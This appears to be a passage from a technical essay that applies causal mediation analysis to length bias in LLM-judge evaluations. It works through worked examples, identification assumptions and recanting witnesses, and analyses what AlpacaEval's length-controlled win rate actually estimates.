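Percentages can mislead when the valid and spurious effects have opposite signs. If an evaluator rewarded the content by 0.30 but penalized the extra tokens by 0.20, the total effect would be 0.10 and the valid part would be 300% of it. Saying that 60% of the effect is valid in the example without an interaction is harmless because both effects have the same sign.

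### Log-odds and win rates

The split also depends on the scale of the score. The table converts the four scores to win rates, first for a baseline response with an even chance of winning and then for one whose log-odds of winning are 2.

| Length | Content | Change in log-odds | Win rate from an even start | Win rate from a strong start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0 | 50.00% | 88.08% |
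| Baseline | Longer response's | 0.30 | 57.44% | 90.89% |
| 100 tokens longer | Baseline | 0.20 | 54.98% | 90.02% |
| 100 tokens longer | Longer response's | 0.55 | 63.41% | 92.76% |

From an even start, the longer response gains 13.41 percentage points. The shortcut is 4.98 points with padding first and 5.97 with content first. From the strong start, the total gain is 4.68 points, and the shortcut is 1.95 points with padding first and 1.87 with content first. Content first therefore gives a larger shortcut from the even start but a smaller one from the strong start, although the evaluator treats length and content the same way in both cases.

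This happens because the same change in log-odds moves a win rate less when the win rate is already close to 100%. From the strong start, this effect slightly outweighs the positive interaction in the log-odds.

Length and content can interact on one scale but not on another. With the original formula, S = 0.6C + 0.2L, the shortcut adds the same amount to the log-odds whether padding or content is added first. Starting from a 50% win rate, however, it adds 4.98 percentage points if padding is added first and 4.80 if content is.

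Steen and Vansteelandt describe a model that makes the choice of scale explicit. It expresses the average outcome, after a chosen transformation, as

β₀ + β₁l + β₂l′ + β₃ll′,

where l is the length along the direct route and l′ is the length along the route through content. With log-odds as the transformed scale, the running example has β₁ = 0.20, β₂ = 0.30 and β₃ = 0.05. The two splits differ only in whether β₃ goes with β₁ or β₂.

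Effects on the log-odds add up, but the corresponding odds ratios multiply. With padding first, the extra tokens multiply the odds of winning by 1.22 and the content multiplies them by 1.42, for a combined factor of 1.73. It would therefore be a mistake to divide an odds ratio into percentages due to length and content.

Log-odds better describe how the evaluator responds to length, since the result doesn't depend on how strong the response already was. Win rates better show how much the shortcut affects a leaderboard. When using win rates, the analyst should convert the four scores for each response before averaging.

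### Dividing length into two components

S(1, C(0)) combines the length of one response with the content of another. In medicine, the equivalent quantity is often impossible to observe, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. In 2010, Robins and Richardson proposed an interpretation that divides the cause into components someone could set separately, instead of imagining the mediator at the value it would have had in other circumstances. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, which they wrote with Shpitser, develops this interpretation further.

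Their example is smoking, with blood pressure as the mediator and heart attacks as the outcome. A cigarette delivers nicotine and many other substances. Suppose nicotine affects the risk of a heart attack only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances do not affect blood pressure. Smokers get both components and people who have quit get neither, so existing data cover only those two combinations.

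Someone who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would have the blood pressure of a person who had quit but would still inhale everything else in the smoke. The difference in heart attacks between smoking these cigarettes and quitting is then the natural direct effect of smoking. Measuring it doesn't require setting a smoker's blood pressure to a particular value, and a trial can check the predicted difference once nicotine-free cigarettes exist.

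For a response, the two components could be room and bulk. Room is the length the writer has in mind when deciding what to say, and bulk is the length of the text the evaluator reads. They are normally equal, since a writer who plans a 300-token answer produces about 300 tokens. But an editor could take a plan for 200 tokens and write it up in 300, or take a plan for 300 and fit it into 200. If room affects the score only through content, and bulk does not affect content, the four combinations have the scores in the running example:

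| Room | Bulk | Equivalent to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 200 tokens | S(0, C(0)) | 0 |
| 300 tokens | 200 tokens | S(0, C(1)) | 0.30 |
| 200 tokens | 300 tokens | S(1, C(0)) | 0.20 |
| 300 tokens | 300 tokens | S(1, C(1)) | 0.55 |

Nguyen and colleagues use a similar pair of components to help explain natural effects. Robins and colleagues go further and require the components to be real things that an experimenter could change, which makes a claim about the direct effect testable.

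This has a practical advantage for text. A person or a language model can at least attempt the instruction "Plan for 300 tokens, then write it in 200", whereas nobody could follow "Set the content to 0.5", because content has no agreed unit. The two conditions on room and bulk may still fail. A writer planning a longer answer may choose a more formal tone, so room would affect the score through something other than content. A writer fitting a long plan into a short text may drop some of the points, so bulk would affect content.

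The order of the changes still matters, because the value of bulk is still 0.20 with little room and 0.25 with more. But each number now describes the result of a specific edit.

Some effects of length may come from neither room nor bulk. Robins and colleagues consider dividing the non-nicotine part of a cigarette into tar and everything else, which would require a trial with eight groups instead of four. Headings could similarly be a third component of length. An experimenter would then vary room, bulk and the number of headings independently and compare eight versions of each response.

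## Assumptions needed to measure each route, and how text strains them

Two of the four scores in the running example never appear in ordinary data. The padded response, scored S(1, C(0)), and the compressed one, scored S(0, C(1)), exist only if someone writes them. An analyst who has only a collection of scored responses must infer the missing scores from those responses. Identification means showing that the data and stated assumptions together determine a causal quantity.

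Choosing lengths at random would not be enough to measure the effect of length through content. Suppose an experimenter asks a model for answers of random lengths, then records whether each answer gives evidence and whether it wins its comparison. In *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) showed that when the mediator and the outcome are both binary, as they are here, the range of average indirect effects compatible with the data always includes zero, so without further assumptions the experiment cannot show whether the effect through content is positive or negative.

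### Five assumptions and the mediation formula

Consistency connects potential outcomes to recorded scores. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) states it as a rule that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. If a 300-token response would make three points, requiring it to make three points does not change its score. Consistency can fail when L and C omit a feature that affects the score. For example, two 300-token responses may make the same three points, one in a hesitant tone and the other in a confident one. If the evaluator scores them differently, "the score at 300 tokens with these three points" has no single value.

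The analyst must also have measured every confounder of three relationships: length and content, length and score, and content and score. The model M and the instruction X confound all three. Confounders of content and score are the easiest to forget, because choosing lengths at random does not remove their effect. In the job-search study that Steen and Vansteelandt discuss, researchers assigned the workshop at random but still had to adjust for participants' earlier depression, which was likely to affect their chances of finding work and their later mood. Writing skill is a similar confounder for responses. A skilled writer includes more relevant facts and also writes clearer sentences, so an evaluator that rewards clarity will appear to reward facts more than it does.

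Measuring each route also requires that length not cause any confounder of content and score. Factual errors probably violate this assumption. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that 94.5% of a model's claims were correct in biographies of about 100 words, compared with 90.5% in biographies of about 500 words. Errors reduce the correct information a response conveys, and an evaluator may also mark a response down for the errors themselves. Adjusting for the error rate blocks part of the route from length to content, but without that adjustment, the relationship between content and score stays confounded.

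Cross-world independence, one of the five assumptions, requires S(l, c), the score at a given length and content, to be independent of C(l′), the content the response would have had at another length. Suppose 100 more tokens would add one unit of content to half of all responses and none to the rest, and the evaluator gives 1.2 points per unit of content to half of all responses and none to the rest. If these are the same half, the average effect through content is 0.60. If they are opposite halves, it is zero, and if the two traits are unrelated, it is 0.30. Separate experiments on the writer and the evaluator would give the same averages in all three cases. Steen and Vansteelandt stress that no study design can guarantee this assumption, because it concerns values from two situations that cannot both occur.

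Overlap requires every level of content to occur at every length among comparable responses. If no short response gives evidence, the data cannot show how the evaluator would score one that did.

Under these assumptions, the mediation formula gives the average of the missing scores. For responses from a single model, it is

average of S(l, C(l′)) = Σ E[S | L = l, C = c, X = x] × P(C = c | L = l′, X = x) × P(X = x),

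where the sum runs over all values of c and x. The formula takes the average scores from responses of one length and weights them by how often each level of content occurs at the other length.

Suppose that a response either gives evidence or does not, that all the instructions are alike, and that the data are as follows.

| | Share giving evidence | Average score without evidence | Average score with evidence |
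|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline length | 20% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 100 tokens longer | 70% | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The baseline responses average 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12. With the longer length but the baseline share of evidence, the average would be 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.34, so the natural direct effect is 0.22. With the baseline length and the longer responses' share of evidence, the average would be 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42, so the natural indirect effect is 0.30. The total effect is 0.57, and the remaining 0.05 is the interaction.

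The calculation works because all four combinations of length and evidence occur. In the original running example, content was exactly 0.5L, so none of the longer responses had the baseline content. Applying the formula there would require averaging over responses that do not exist.

Some of these requirements have substitutes. Steen and Vansteelandt show that hidden confounding of the mediator and the outcome is not a problem if a measured variable carries the whole effect of the cause on the mediator. An outline written before the response might be such a variable. The analyst could use it in place of content if the available length affected content only through the outline, the outline affected the score only through content, and no hidden factor affected both the outline and the rest of the process.

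An effect may be identifiable from the data on average but not within a particular group. Malinsky and colleagues give a graph in which this happens and a procedure that finds a formula for the effect within a group whenever one exists. An analyst may therefore be able to estimate the average shortcut over all instructions but not the shortcut for, say, legal questions.

### What the evaluator supplies and what it does not

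A learned evaluator is in some ways much easier to study than a patient or a job seeker. Its score depends only on the instruction, the text and perhaps some random variation, which repeated queries can average out. Once the instruction is fixed, nothing outside the text can affect both the text and the score. An experimenter can also submit any text, including one that no model would have written.

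The objection to cross-world independence is weaker when the evaluator is an LLM. Imai and colleagues propose a crossover design, in which a participant goes through one experiment and then a second with the treatment reversed and the mediator held at its earlier value. Unlike a person, who may remember the first round, an LLM judge can start the second in a fresh session with no memory of it. The experimenter can also ask the writing model for both a short and a long answer to the same instruction. Experimenters can therefore observe much of what they could not in a medical study, provided that someone can write a text with the length of one answer and the content of the other.

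None of this removes confounding between content and score, because clarity and tone are in the text but not in C. Adjusting for the whole text also fails, for a reason Gui and Veitch (2022) explain in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*. They consider how an email's politeness affects the time a reply takes. The text determines whether an email is polite, so no polite email has the same text as a rude one, and the adjustment leaves nothing to compare. Length has the same problem, since responses with the same text have the same word count.

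Their solution keeps only the information in the text that helps predict the outcome. A language model predicts two outcomes for each text, one as if it were polite and the other as if it were rude, and the analyst adjusts for these two numbers alone. This discards features that reveal politeness but have no bearing on the reply. The method also includes a check for overlap, which has failed if the two numbers still predict politeness almost perfectly. In their tests, simply averaging the difference between the two predictions instead gave biased estimates, with confidence intervals that almost never contained the true value.

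For length, the method could discard features that track word count without affecting the score, but not content, which predicts both. The method also assumes that readers perceive the attribute as the writer intended it. In terms of room and bulk, it assumes that the planned length always equals the actual length.

Content also has to be measured, and any count of relevant, correct points will contain errors. In the linear example, S = 0.6C + 0.2L, suppose content varies somewhat among responses of the same length, but half of the variation in *measured* content at a given length is random error. A regression on length and measured content will then estimate the direct effect of length as 0.35 instead of 0.20, and the effect through content as 0.15 instead of 0.30. The total is still 0.50, so the analyst can't detect the error from it.

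This gets worse when length and content are more closely correlated. If the real variation in content at a given length falls to a quarter of what it was while the measurement error stays the same, only a fifth of the measured variation is real. The regression then estimates the shortcut at 0.44, more than double its true value. Random error in measuring content therefore makes an evaluator that rewards content appear to reward length.

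### The recanting witness on a leaderboard

A leaderboard compares models, so the natural cause to study is the model, M, rather than length, L. Its designer may want to remove every path that ends in the arrow L → S and keep the paths that reach the score through content. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives a test for whether data can identify such an effect.

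One example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as often as they would have without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and by leading to antibiotics. For the direct path, each patient must have the pneumonia that AZT causes. For the path through antibiotics, the same patient must have whatever pneumonia would have occurred without AZT. Pneumonia is therefore a recanting witness. The same question can be answered for painkillers, because headaches affect survival only by leading to painkillers.

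In general, a variable W is a recanting witness if three paths exist:

- a path from the cause to W that the analyst keeps;
- a path from W to the outcome that the analyst keeps;
- a path from W to the outcome that the analyst blocks.

Avin and colleagues proved that if such a variable exists, even the results of every possible experiment do not identify the effect. If no such variable exists, and no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones, experiments do identify the effect.

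The proof uses two imaginary worlds that no experiment can tell apart. In terms of length, suppose one model writes long answers to two-thirds of instructions and another to one-third. In one world, switching from the first model to the second makes every long answer short and every short answer long. In the other, the switch shortens a third of the answers and leaves the rest unchanged. Each model's share of long answers is the same in both worlds. Telling them apart would require knowing how a response's length under one model relates to its length under the other.

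We can apply the test to the two graphs, with arrows from M to both length and content. C₁ is the content of the response from the model being ranked, and L₀ is the length that a baseline model would write. In either graph, the designer wants the score of a response with content C₁ and length L₀.

In Graph A, where length makes room for content, the witness is L. It must equal the baseline model's length, L₀, on its direct path to the score, but the ranked model's length on the path through content, to produce C₁. In Graph B, where content requires words, the witness is C. It must equal the ranked model's content, C₁, on its direct path to the score, but the baseline model's content on the path through length, to produce L₀.

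Taking length as the cause changes the answer:

| | Cause: the model, M | Cause: length, L |
|---|---|---|
| **Graph A** | L is a recanting witness, so data do not identify the effect without a further assumption | No witness. Removing L → S leaves the natural indirect effect through content |
| **Graph B** | C is a recanting witness, so data do not identify the effect without a further assumption | No witness. Removing L → S leaves nothing, and C is a confounder to adjust for |

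The entries for length as the cause still depend on the assumptions above, including a good measure of content.

Linear models are an exception, as Avin and colleagues note. With S = 0.6C + 0.2L, the average score the designer wants is 0.6 times the average of C₁ plus 0.2 times the average of L₀, and each average can be computed from one model's responses. If S also includes the interaction 0.1·C·L, the designer needs the average of C₁ × L₀ as well. Suppose C₁ is 1 for half the instructions and 0 for the rest, while L₀ is 2 for half and 0 for the rest. The interaction adds 0.10 if the high values fall on the same instructions, 0.05 if they are unrelated, and nothing if they fall on opposite ones.

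Leaderboards have an advantage over drug trials here, because both models usually answer the same instructions. If someone measured content, C₁ and L₀ would both be available for each instruction. That would fill much of the gap, but each answer is one random draw from what the model might have written, and the data do not show which draw from one model corresponds to which draw from the other. The analyst would have to assume that the draws are independent given the instruction. Leaderboard data also include only models, instructions, lengths and results, not content, so they do not identify the effect on their own under either graph. The regression that AlpacaEval uses to adjust its win rates for length has no term for content either, which can bias the result.

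Le and colleagues examine a substitute for the unidentifiable effects. It replaces one of the witness's two conflicting values with a random draw, called its recanting twin, from the values the witness could take. The substitute equals the original effect in a linear model where the witness and the later mediator do not interact, but it can mislead in other cases. Across 320 simulated settings, the substitute and original effects had opposite signs in 5 to 43% of cases, depending on the scenario, and ranked the paths differently in 15 to 56%. The disagreement rate depended heavily on the correlation between the witness's two values, which cannot be learned from medical data. Paired answers to the same instruction give at least some information about it.

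A designer could also block M → L, which answers a different question. This arrow leaves the cause, and Avin and colleagues show that every identifiable effect of this kind is equivalent to one that blocks only such arrows. In Graph A, blocking M → L gives the score the ranked model would get if it wrote at the baseline model's length, with only the content it would include at that length. In Graph B, it removes the effect of the ranked model's tendency to use more words for the same content, but keeps the words its extra content requires and any undeserved credit for them.

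Even these narrower questions require the two models to sometimes write answers of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on language models for medicine, compares several fine-tuned models with the models they came from. In four of these comparisons, only 6 to 50 questions had answers of similar length. Another comparison, between two medical models based on Gemma, did not have this problem. Their answers averaged 5,533 and 5,478 characters over 516 questions. Researchers therefore need to check the overlap in length for each pair of models.

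### Isolated effects of language

Some analysts want only the direct effect of a feature of the text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, divide a text into the feature under study and everything else. The isolated effect is the average change in the outcome when the feature changes from absent to present and everything else has the same distribution in both cases:

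isolated effect = average of [Y(1, rest) − Y(0, rest)].

Y is the outcome, and the analyst chooses the distribution of "rest". For example, if the feature is whether a response exceeds 200 words, the rest includes its content, tone and formatting.

The choice of distribution matters for the same reason as the order of changes did. In the example with evidence, padding has an effect of 0.20 without evidence and 0.30 with it. If the rest of the text follows the baseline responses, 20% of which give evidence, the isolated effect is 0.22, the padding-first value of the shortcut. If it follows the longer responses, 70% of which give evidence, the effect is 0.27, the content-first value. Lin and colleagues estimate the effect over either all the texts or only those that have the feature, and the second choice corresponds to content first.

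Nobody can record everything else about a text, so the analyst has to summarize it. The summary might be counts of words in certain categories, or an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that a language model computes to represent the text. Lin and colleagues measure the quality of a summary in two ways:

- fidelity, σ², is the average squared error when a model predicts the outcome from the feature and the summary;
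- overlap, ν², is the average squared weight that the method gives to each text.

The weights compensate for how unusual a response's length is, given a summary of its text. If a response with a given summary has a 50% chance of being short, a short response with that summary gets a weight of 2. If the chance is 1%, the weight is 100, and a few such responses can dominate the estimate. A richer summary usually predicts the outcome better, which improves fidelity, but it also predicts the feature better, which worsens overlap. This trade-off is likely to be severe for length, because a summary detailed enough to capture a response's content will also reveal roughly how long it is.

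The error from leaving something out of the summary has a limit:

|estimate − true effect| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

C_Y measures how much the omitted information would add to predicting the outcome, and C_D measures how much it would add to calculating the weights (the C does not stand for content). Neither can be estimated from the data, so the analyst has to propose values. The size of the estimate divided by σν is the robustness value, which is how large C_Y × C_D must be before the estimate could have the wrong sign. If the estimated shortcut is 0.20, σ is 1 and ν is 2, the robustness value is 0.10, so omitted information with C_Y = 0.5 and C_D = 0.2 could account for the whole shortcut.

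Lin and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews, with an artificial count of "helpful" votes that they generated from ten categories of words, so they knew the true effect of each category. As they adjusted for more of the other categories, from two up to all nine, the estimates moved closer to the truth because the improvement in fidelity outweighed the worsening of overlap.

Their test on real outcomes used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. Almost every summary gave an estimate in the right direction, but all the confidence intervals included both zero and the trial's result. The embedding from the MPNet model had far worse overlap than the other summaries. Compressing it to 200 numbers improved its overlap and brought its estimate within the trial's confidence interval. The method works when the analyst can list what matters, as with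 the reviews, but the Reddit test is too imprecise to show that it works when the analyst can't, which is usually the case for the content of a response.

### Proxies for content that nobody has measured

Two recent methods replace a hidden variable with a pair of imperfect measurements, called proxies. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers hidden confounders when the recanting witness is recorded. Its example is whether prenatal care prevents premature births by preventing preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Care may also lead women to stop smoking, which affects both preeclampsia and premature birth, so smoking is the witness. Exposure to violence or racism may affect all of these, but the birth records do not include it. In Graph A, the witness is length, which is recorded, and the hidden confounder might be the writer's skill. The method would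 still need a measure of content, since content is the mediator.

*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) allows the witness to be hidden, as in Graph B. Content would be the hidden witness and length the mediator. The paper identifies the effect along M → L → S with content at its baseline value, which is how much a response with the baseline model's content would gain from the ranked model's wordiness. This effect excludes credit for the words that additional content requires.

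The method needs two proxies for content, W and Z. Among responses to the same instruction with the same content, W must be unrelated to the model, the length and Z. Z may depend on the model, but once the model is also fixed, Z must be unrelated to the length and the score. Both proxies must also vary enough with content to distinguish its levels, so if content has ten levels, each proxy needs at least ten. The analyst then looks for a bridge function, a formula in W and length whose average matches the average score at every level of content. Z lets the analyst find this function without observing content.

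One possible proxy is the number of facts that a language model finds in a response, but this count may depend on length even when content is the same, because a longer text gives the model more chances to count a repeated point twice. Two such counts may also share mistakes, which would make W and Z related. Verdicts from several judges are no better if the judges share a preference for length. A score from a person who sees only a list of the response's claims would be closer to a valid proxy, as long as whoever compiled the list worked equally well from long and short texts.

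Even valid proxies would not make up for missing combinations of length and content. Wu and colleagues still assume that every combination can occur under each model and that cross-world independence holds. If the ranked model never conveys a given amount of content at the baseline model's length, the analyst has to extrapolate or have someone write the missing responses.

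## What the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate estimates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 fixed instructions. For each instruction, an LLM judge compares the evaluated model's response with a baseline model's and gives the probability that the evaluated model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's raw win rate. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline.

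Developers could raise a model's original AlpacaEval win rate by making it write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's. It became AlpacaEval's default metric in March 2024.

### The regression

The method starts with a logistic regression. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, it predicts the log-odds that the judge prefers the model's response:

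log-odds = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / SD) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ.

- θₘ − θ_b is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- ΔL is the length of the model's response minus the length of the baseline's, SD is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight on length.
- γₓ describes how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how strongly the model's advantage depends on that difficulty.

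The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Length adds 0.76φ to the log-odds when a response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and 0.96φ when it is two. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected extra length to have diminishing returns. The formula treats 20 extra tokens the same way in a short answer as in a long one. The LMSYS (2024) correction for human votes instead divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers.

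Dubois and colleagues first fit the regression to all the models together, with ψₘ − ψ_b fixed at 1, and keep only the difficulty of each instruction. They then estimate the other three quantities for each model separately, so that adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores of earlier ones. Regularization, a penalty on large coefficients, limits overfitting.

Finally, they delete the length term, convert the remaining log-odds to a probability for each instruction, and average:

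length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ].

Here logistic is the Bradley-Terry conversion from log-odds to a probability. The result still behaves like a win rate, since the baseline scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns 40% into 60%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of LLM judges' consistency, points out that the correction changes the average but not the judge's individual verdicts.

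The weight φ comes from comparing instructions on which a model wrote much more than the baseline with instructions on which it wrote less. Those responses may differ in content as well as length, because nobody rewrites the same response to a different length.

### The original tests

Dubois and colleagues prompted several models either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as they could while giving all necessary information. A metric that is easy to game would produce very different scores under these prompts.

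| Model | Raw win rate: standard prompt (concise to verbose) | Length-controlled: standard prompt (concise to verbose) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 50.0 (22.9 to 64.3) | 50.0 (41.9 to 51.6) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 (13.7 to 24.6) | 23.7 (23.0 to 23.2) |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 (9.2 to 24.4) | 25.3 (18.2 to 30.3) |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 (9.4 to 23.2) | 30.2 (21.6 to 33.8) |

The correction reduced the range from 41.4 percentage points to 9.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and almost eliminated it for Mixtral, but the older GPT-4's range only fell from 13.8 points to 12.2. Some of the remaining variation may be valid, because a model asked for more detail can add detail that is useful. The test measures how stable the metric is, so a metric that gave no credit for useful detail would do better than one that did.

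Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people vote between the responses of two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the length-controlled one. The bootstrap p-value for this improvement was 0.07, slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Models with short responses gained the most. The older GPT-4, whose responses were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places.

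A third test attacked the metric by cutting almost all of GPT-4's responses down to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate of this truncated set was 3.7%. Without regularization of the length term, the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because short responses nearly always lost and the regression attributed this to their length. Regularizing φ makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first, which lowered the figure to 12.2%.

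Two other length corrections already existed. The length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate on responses longer than the baseline's and its win rate on shorter responses. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Test | Raw | Length-controlled | Length-normalized | Length-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
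| Variation across the verbosity prompts | 26% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Gain from truncation, in points | 0.0 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 40.8 |

The length-balanced metric is very vulnerable to truncation because a few intact responses can make up the whole "longer" group and so count for half the score. Length normalization resists this attack best, but Dubois and colleagues preferred length control because it did better on the other two measures and has a clearer interpretation as a direct effect.

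### A direct effect of the model, not of length

In this analysis, the model, M, is the cause and length is a mediator. Dubois and colleagues call features such as length "undesirable mediators". They assume that the judge's preference combines a direct effect, which reflects the quality of the response, with indirect effects that pass through spurious variables. AlpacaEval's documentation likewise describes the metric as an estimate of the controlled direct effect, obtained by fixing the difference in length at zero.

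Length carries part of the model's effect on the win rate, so blocking it removes that part instead of correcting an estimate of the effect. Length cannot be a confounder here, because the length of a response does not affect which model wrote it. Some later papers still describe it as one. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the same formula, says that it removes length as a "confounding factor". Dubois and colleagues also use the word "confounder" in places.

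Fixing length blocks every path from the model to the score that passes through length. In Graph A, where length makes room for content, there are two such paths:

- M → L → S, the shortcut;
- M → L → C → S, the credit for content that the extra length made room for.

The length-controlled win rate is meant to exclude both, while still giving the model credit for what it would say at the baseline's length. In Graph B, where content requires words, every path through length ends in the arrow L → S, so blocking those paths removes only the shortcut. The target is therefore right in Graph B and wrong in Graph A, at least for a designer who wants to reward content however it came about.

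The choice of reference length can also affect the ranking, because each model has its own φ. Suppose one model has log-odds of 0.2 at equal length and a φ of 0.5, while another has log-odds of 0.3 and a φ of 0.1. The second ranks higher at the baseline's length. If both models' responses were one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, their log-odds would be 0.58 and 0.38, and the first would rank higher. Dubois and colleagues list the comparison at equal length as a simplifying assumption.

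### Graph A: an accurate estimate of the wrong quantity

In the running example, C = 0.5L and S = 0.6C + 0.2L, with length in hundreds of tokens. Consider a model that is identical to the baseline except that it writes 200 more tokens on average, so L = 2. The extra length adds one unit of content, so C = 1. The model's score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, which gives a raw win rate of 73.1%. If the judge rewarded only the content, the score would be 0.6 and the win rate would be 64.6%.

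This example assumes a linear length term and no regularization. The log-odds rise by 0.5 with each additional 100 tokens, of which 0.3 comes through content and 0.2 through the shortcut. The regression therefore estimates a length weight of 0.5 per 100 tokens and no general advantage for the model. Deleting the length term removes the full 1.0 in log-odds, leaving a length-controlled win rate of 50%.

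A second model also writes 200 tokens more, but all of it is padding.

| Model | Raw win rate | Valid route alone | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 more tokens, with one more unit of content | 73.1% | 64.6% | 50% |
| 200 more tokens of padding | 59.9% | 50% | 50% |

The metric gives both models the same score. It removes the effect of the shortcut from both scores, but also all the credit that the first model deserves. More data would not help, because the metric estimates the win rate at the baseline's length, and the first model's win rate at that length is 50%.

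The same problem affects models that are good at deciding when to write more. Suppose extra length is useful on half the instructions, where it adds 0.5 to the log-odds per 100 tokens, and makes no difference on the rest. One model writes 200 more tokens only where this helps, and another writes 200 more only where it doesn't. Unless the instruction term captures the difference, both get a length-controlled win rate of 50%, although the first has a raw win rate of 61.6%. *One Bias After Another* raises the related concern that an adjustment learned across all the examples may not hold for a particular prompt, where the effect of length can differ.

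How often this matters depends on what longer responses contain. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, found that length influences judges' preferences through the amount of information in the response, which is closer to Graph A than to a reward for length alone. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences scored lower than expected on AlpacaEval 2. The paper suggests that the length correction was responsible, since the model's responses were about 200 characters longer than the comparison model's. The penalty was fair if the extra text was padding, but it hid a real improvement if that text contained useful detail.

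### Graph B: the right quantity, with a biased estimate

Now suppose that content determines length. Measure content in units that each take 100 tokens to express, so that

L = C + padding

S = 0.6C + 0.2L.

Content and padding vary independently and by equal amounts across responses, so content accounts for half the variation in length. A response that is 100 tokens longer therefore has on average half a unit more content, which contributes 0.3. The true weight on length is 0.2. Because the regression doesn't include content, its estimated weight on length also includes the 0.3, for a total of 0.5.

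A model that conveys one more unit of content than the baseline, with the same amount of padding, writes 100 more tokens. Its score is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, which is a win rate of 69.0%. The correct adjustment would subtract 0.2 and leave 0.6, a win rate of 64.6%, but the regression subtracts 0.5 and leaves 0.3, a win rate of 57.4%.

The error depends on how the model differs from the baseline:

| Difference from the baseline | Raw log-odds | Correct adjustment | Regression's adjustment |
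|---|---|---|---|
| One more unit of content | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 more tokens of padding | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| One more unit of content and 100 fewer tokens of padding | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The win rate of the model that only adds padding drops to 42.6%, below 50%, so the regression subtracts more than the judge's bias added. Only the model that adds content without adding words gets the right score.

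If content accounts for a share r of the variation in length, the regression gives the more informative model 0.6 × (1 − r) instead of 0.6. The error is small when padding causes most of the variation. It is largest for models that rarely pad, because their length mostly reflects content, so r is close to 1 and the estimate is close to 0.

The estimated length weight is 0.5 in both graphs. In Graph A this is the full effect of making a response longer, but in Graph B that effect is only 0.2. AlpacaEval's data aren't enough to determine which graph applies. The instruction term helps a little in Graph B because it can absorb differences in content that all models share on a given instruction, but not those specific to one model.

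The truncation attack exploits an extreme form of this bias. The truncated responses lost because they had no content, but without regularization the regression attributed the losses to their length. Regularizing φ reduces this error, but Dubois and colleagues made the penalty weak enough to have no noticeable effect on ordinary models, so it does little to correct the same bias there.

Kishore's simulated language test is a case of Graph B. Learners write requests, and the more appropriate ones contain supportive phrases, which add words. Length correlates at 0.38 with the human ratings and at 0.56 with the LLM ratings. Kishore suggests controlling for length in later analyses, but here that would also remove some of the credit for appropriate phrasing. Calibrating the LLM's ratings against human ones, which Kishore also suggests, could preserve that credit.

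### Models that always write more

Both worked cases assume that a model's responses are sometimes about as long as the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) calls this overlap assumption positivity and points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check it. One of the paper's models wrote responses on average 1,883 characters longer than those of the model it started from. Its length-controlled win rate seemed too high given its results on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers, and the paper suggests a lack of overlap as a possible reason.

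The formula shows how this could happen. If all of a model's responses are at least two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh term is always between 0.96 and 1, so it is almost constant and the regression can't distinguish it from the model's general advantage. Because the regularization favors attributing wins to the model, much of the benefit of length ends up in θₘ, where deleting the length term does not remove it. Lack of overlap can therefore make the metric too high for a verbose model, even though it was too low in both worked cases. The paper's suggested solution is to prompt such models for shorter or longer answers and score those.

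### Resistance to gaming and agreement with voters

The metric's defenders can accept that it gives informative models too little credit and still prefer it. Developers have a reason to exploit any reward for length on a public leaderboard, and adding one sentence to the baseline model's prompt raised its raw win rate by 14 points. Preventing this may justify some unfairness to models with good long answers.

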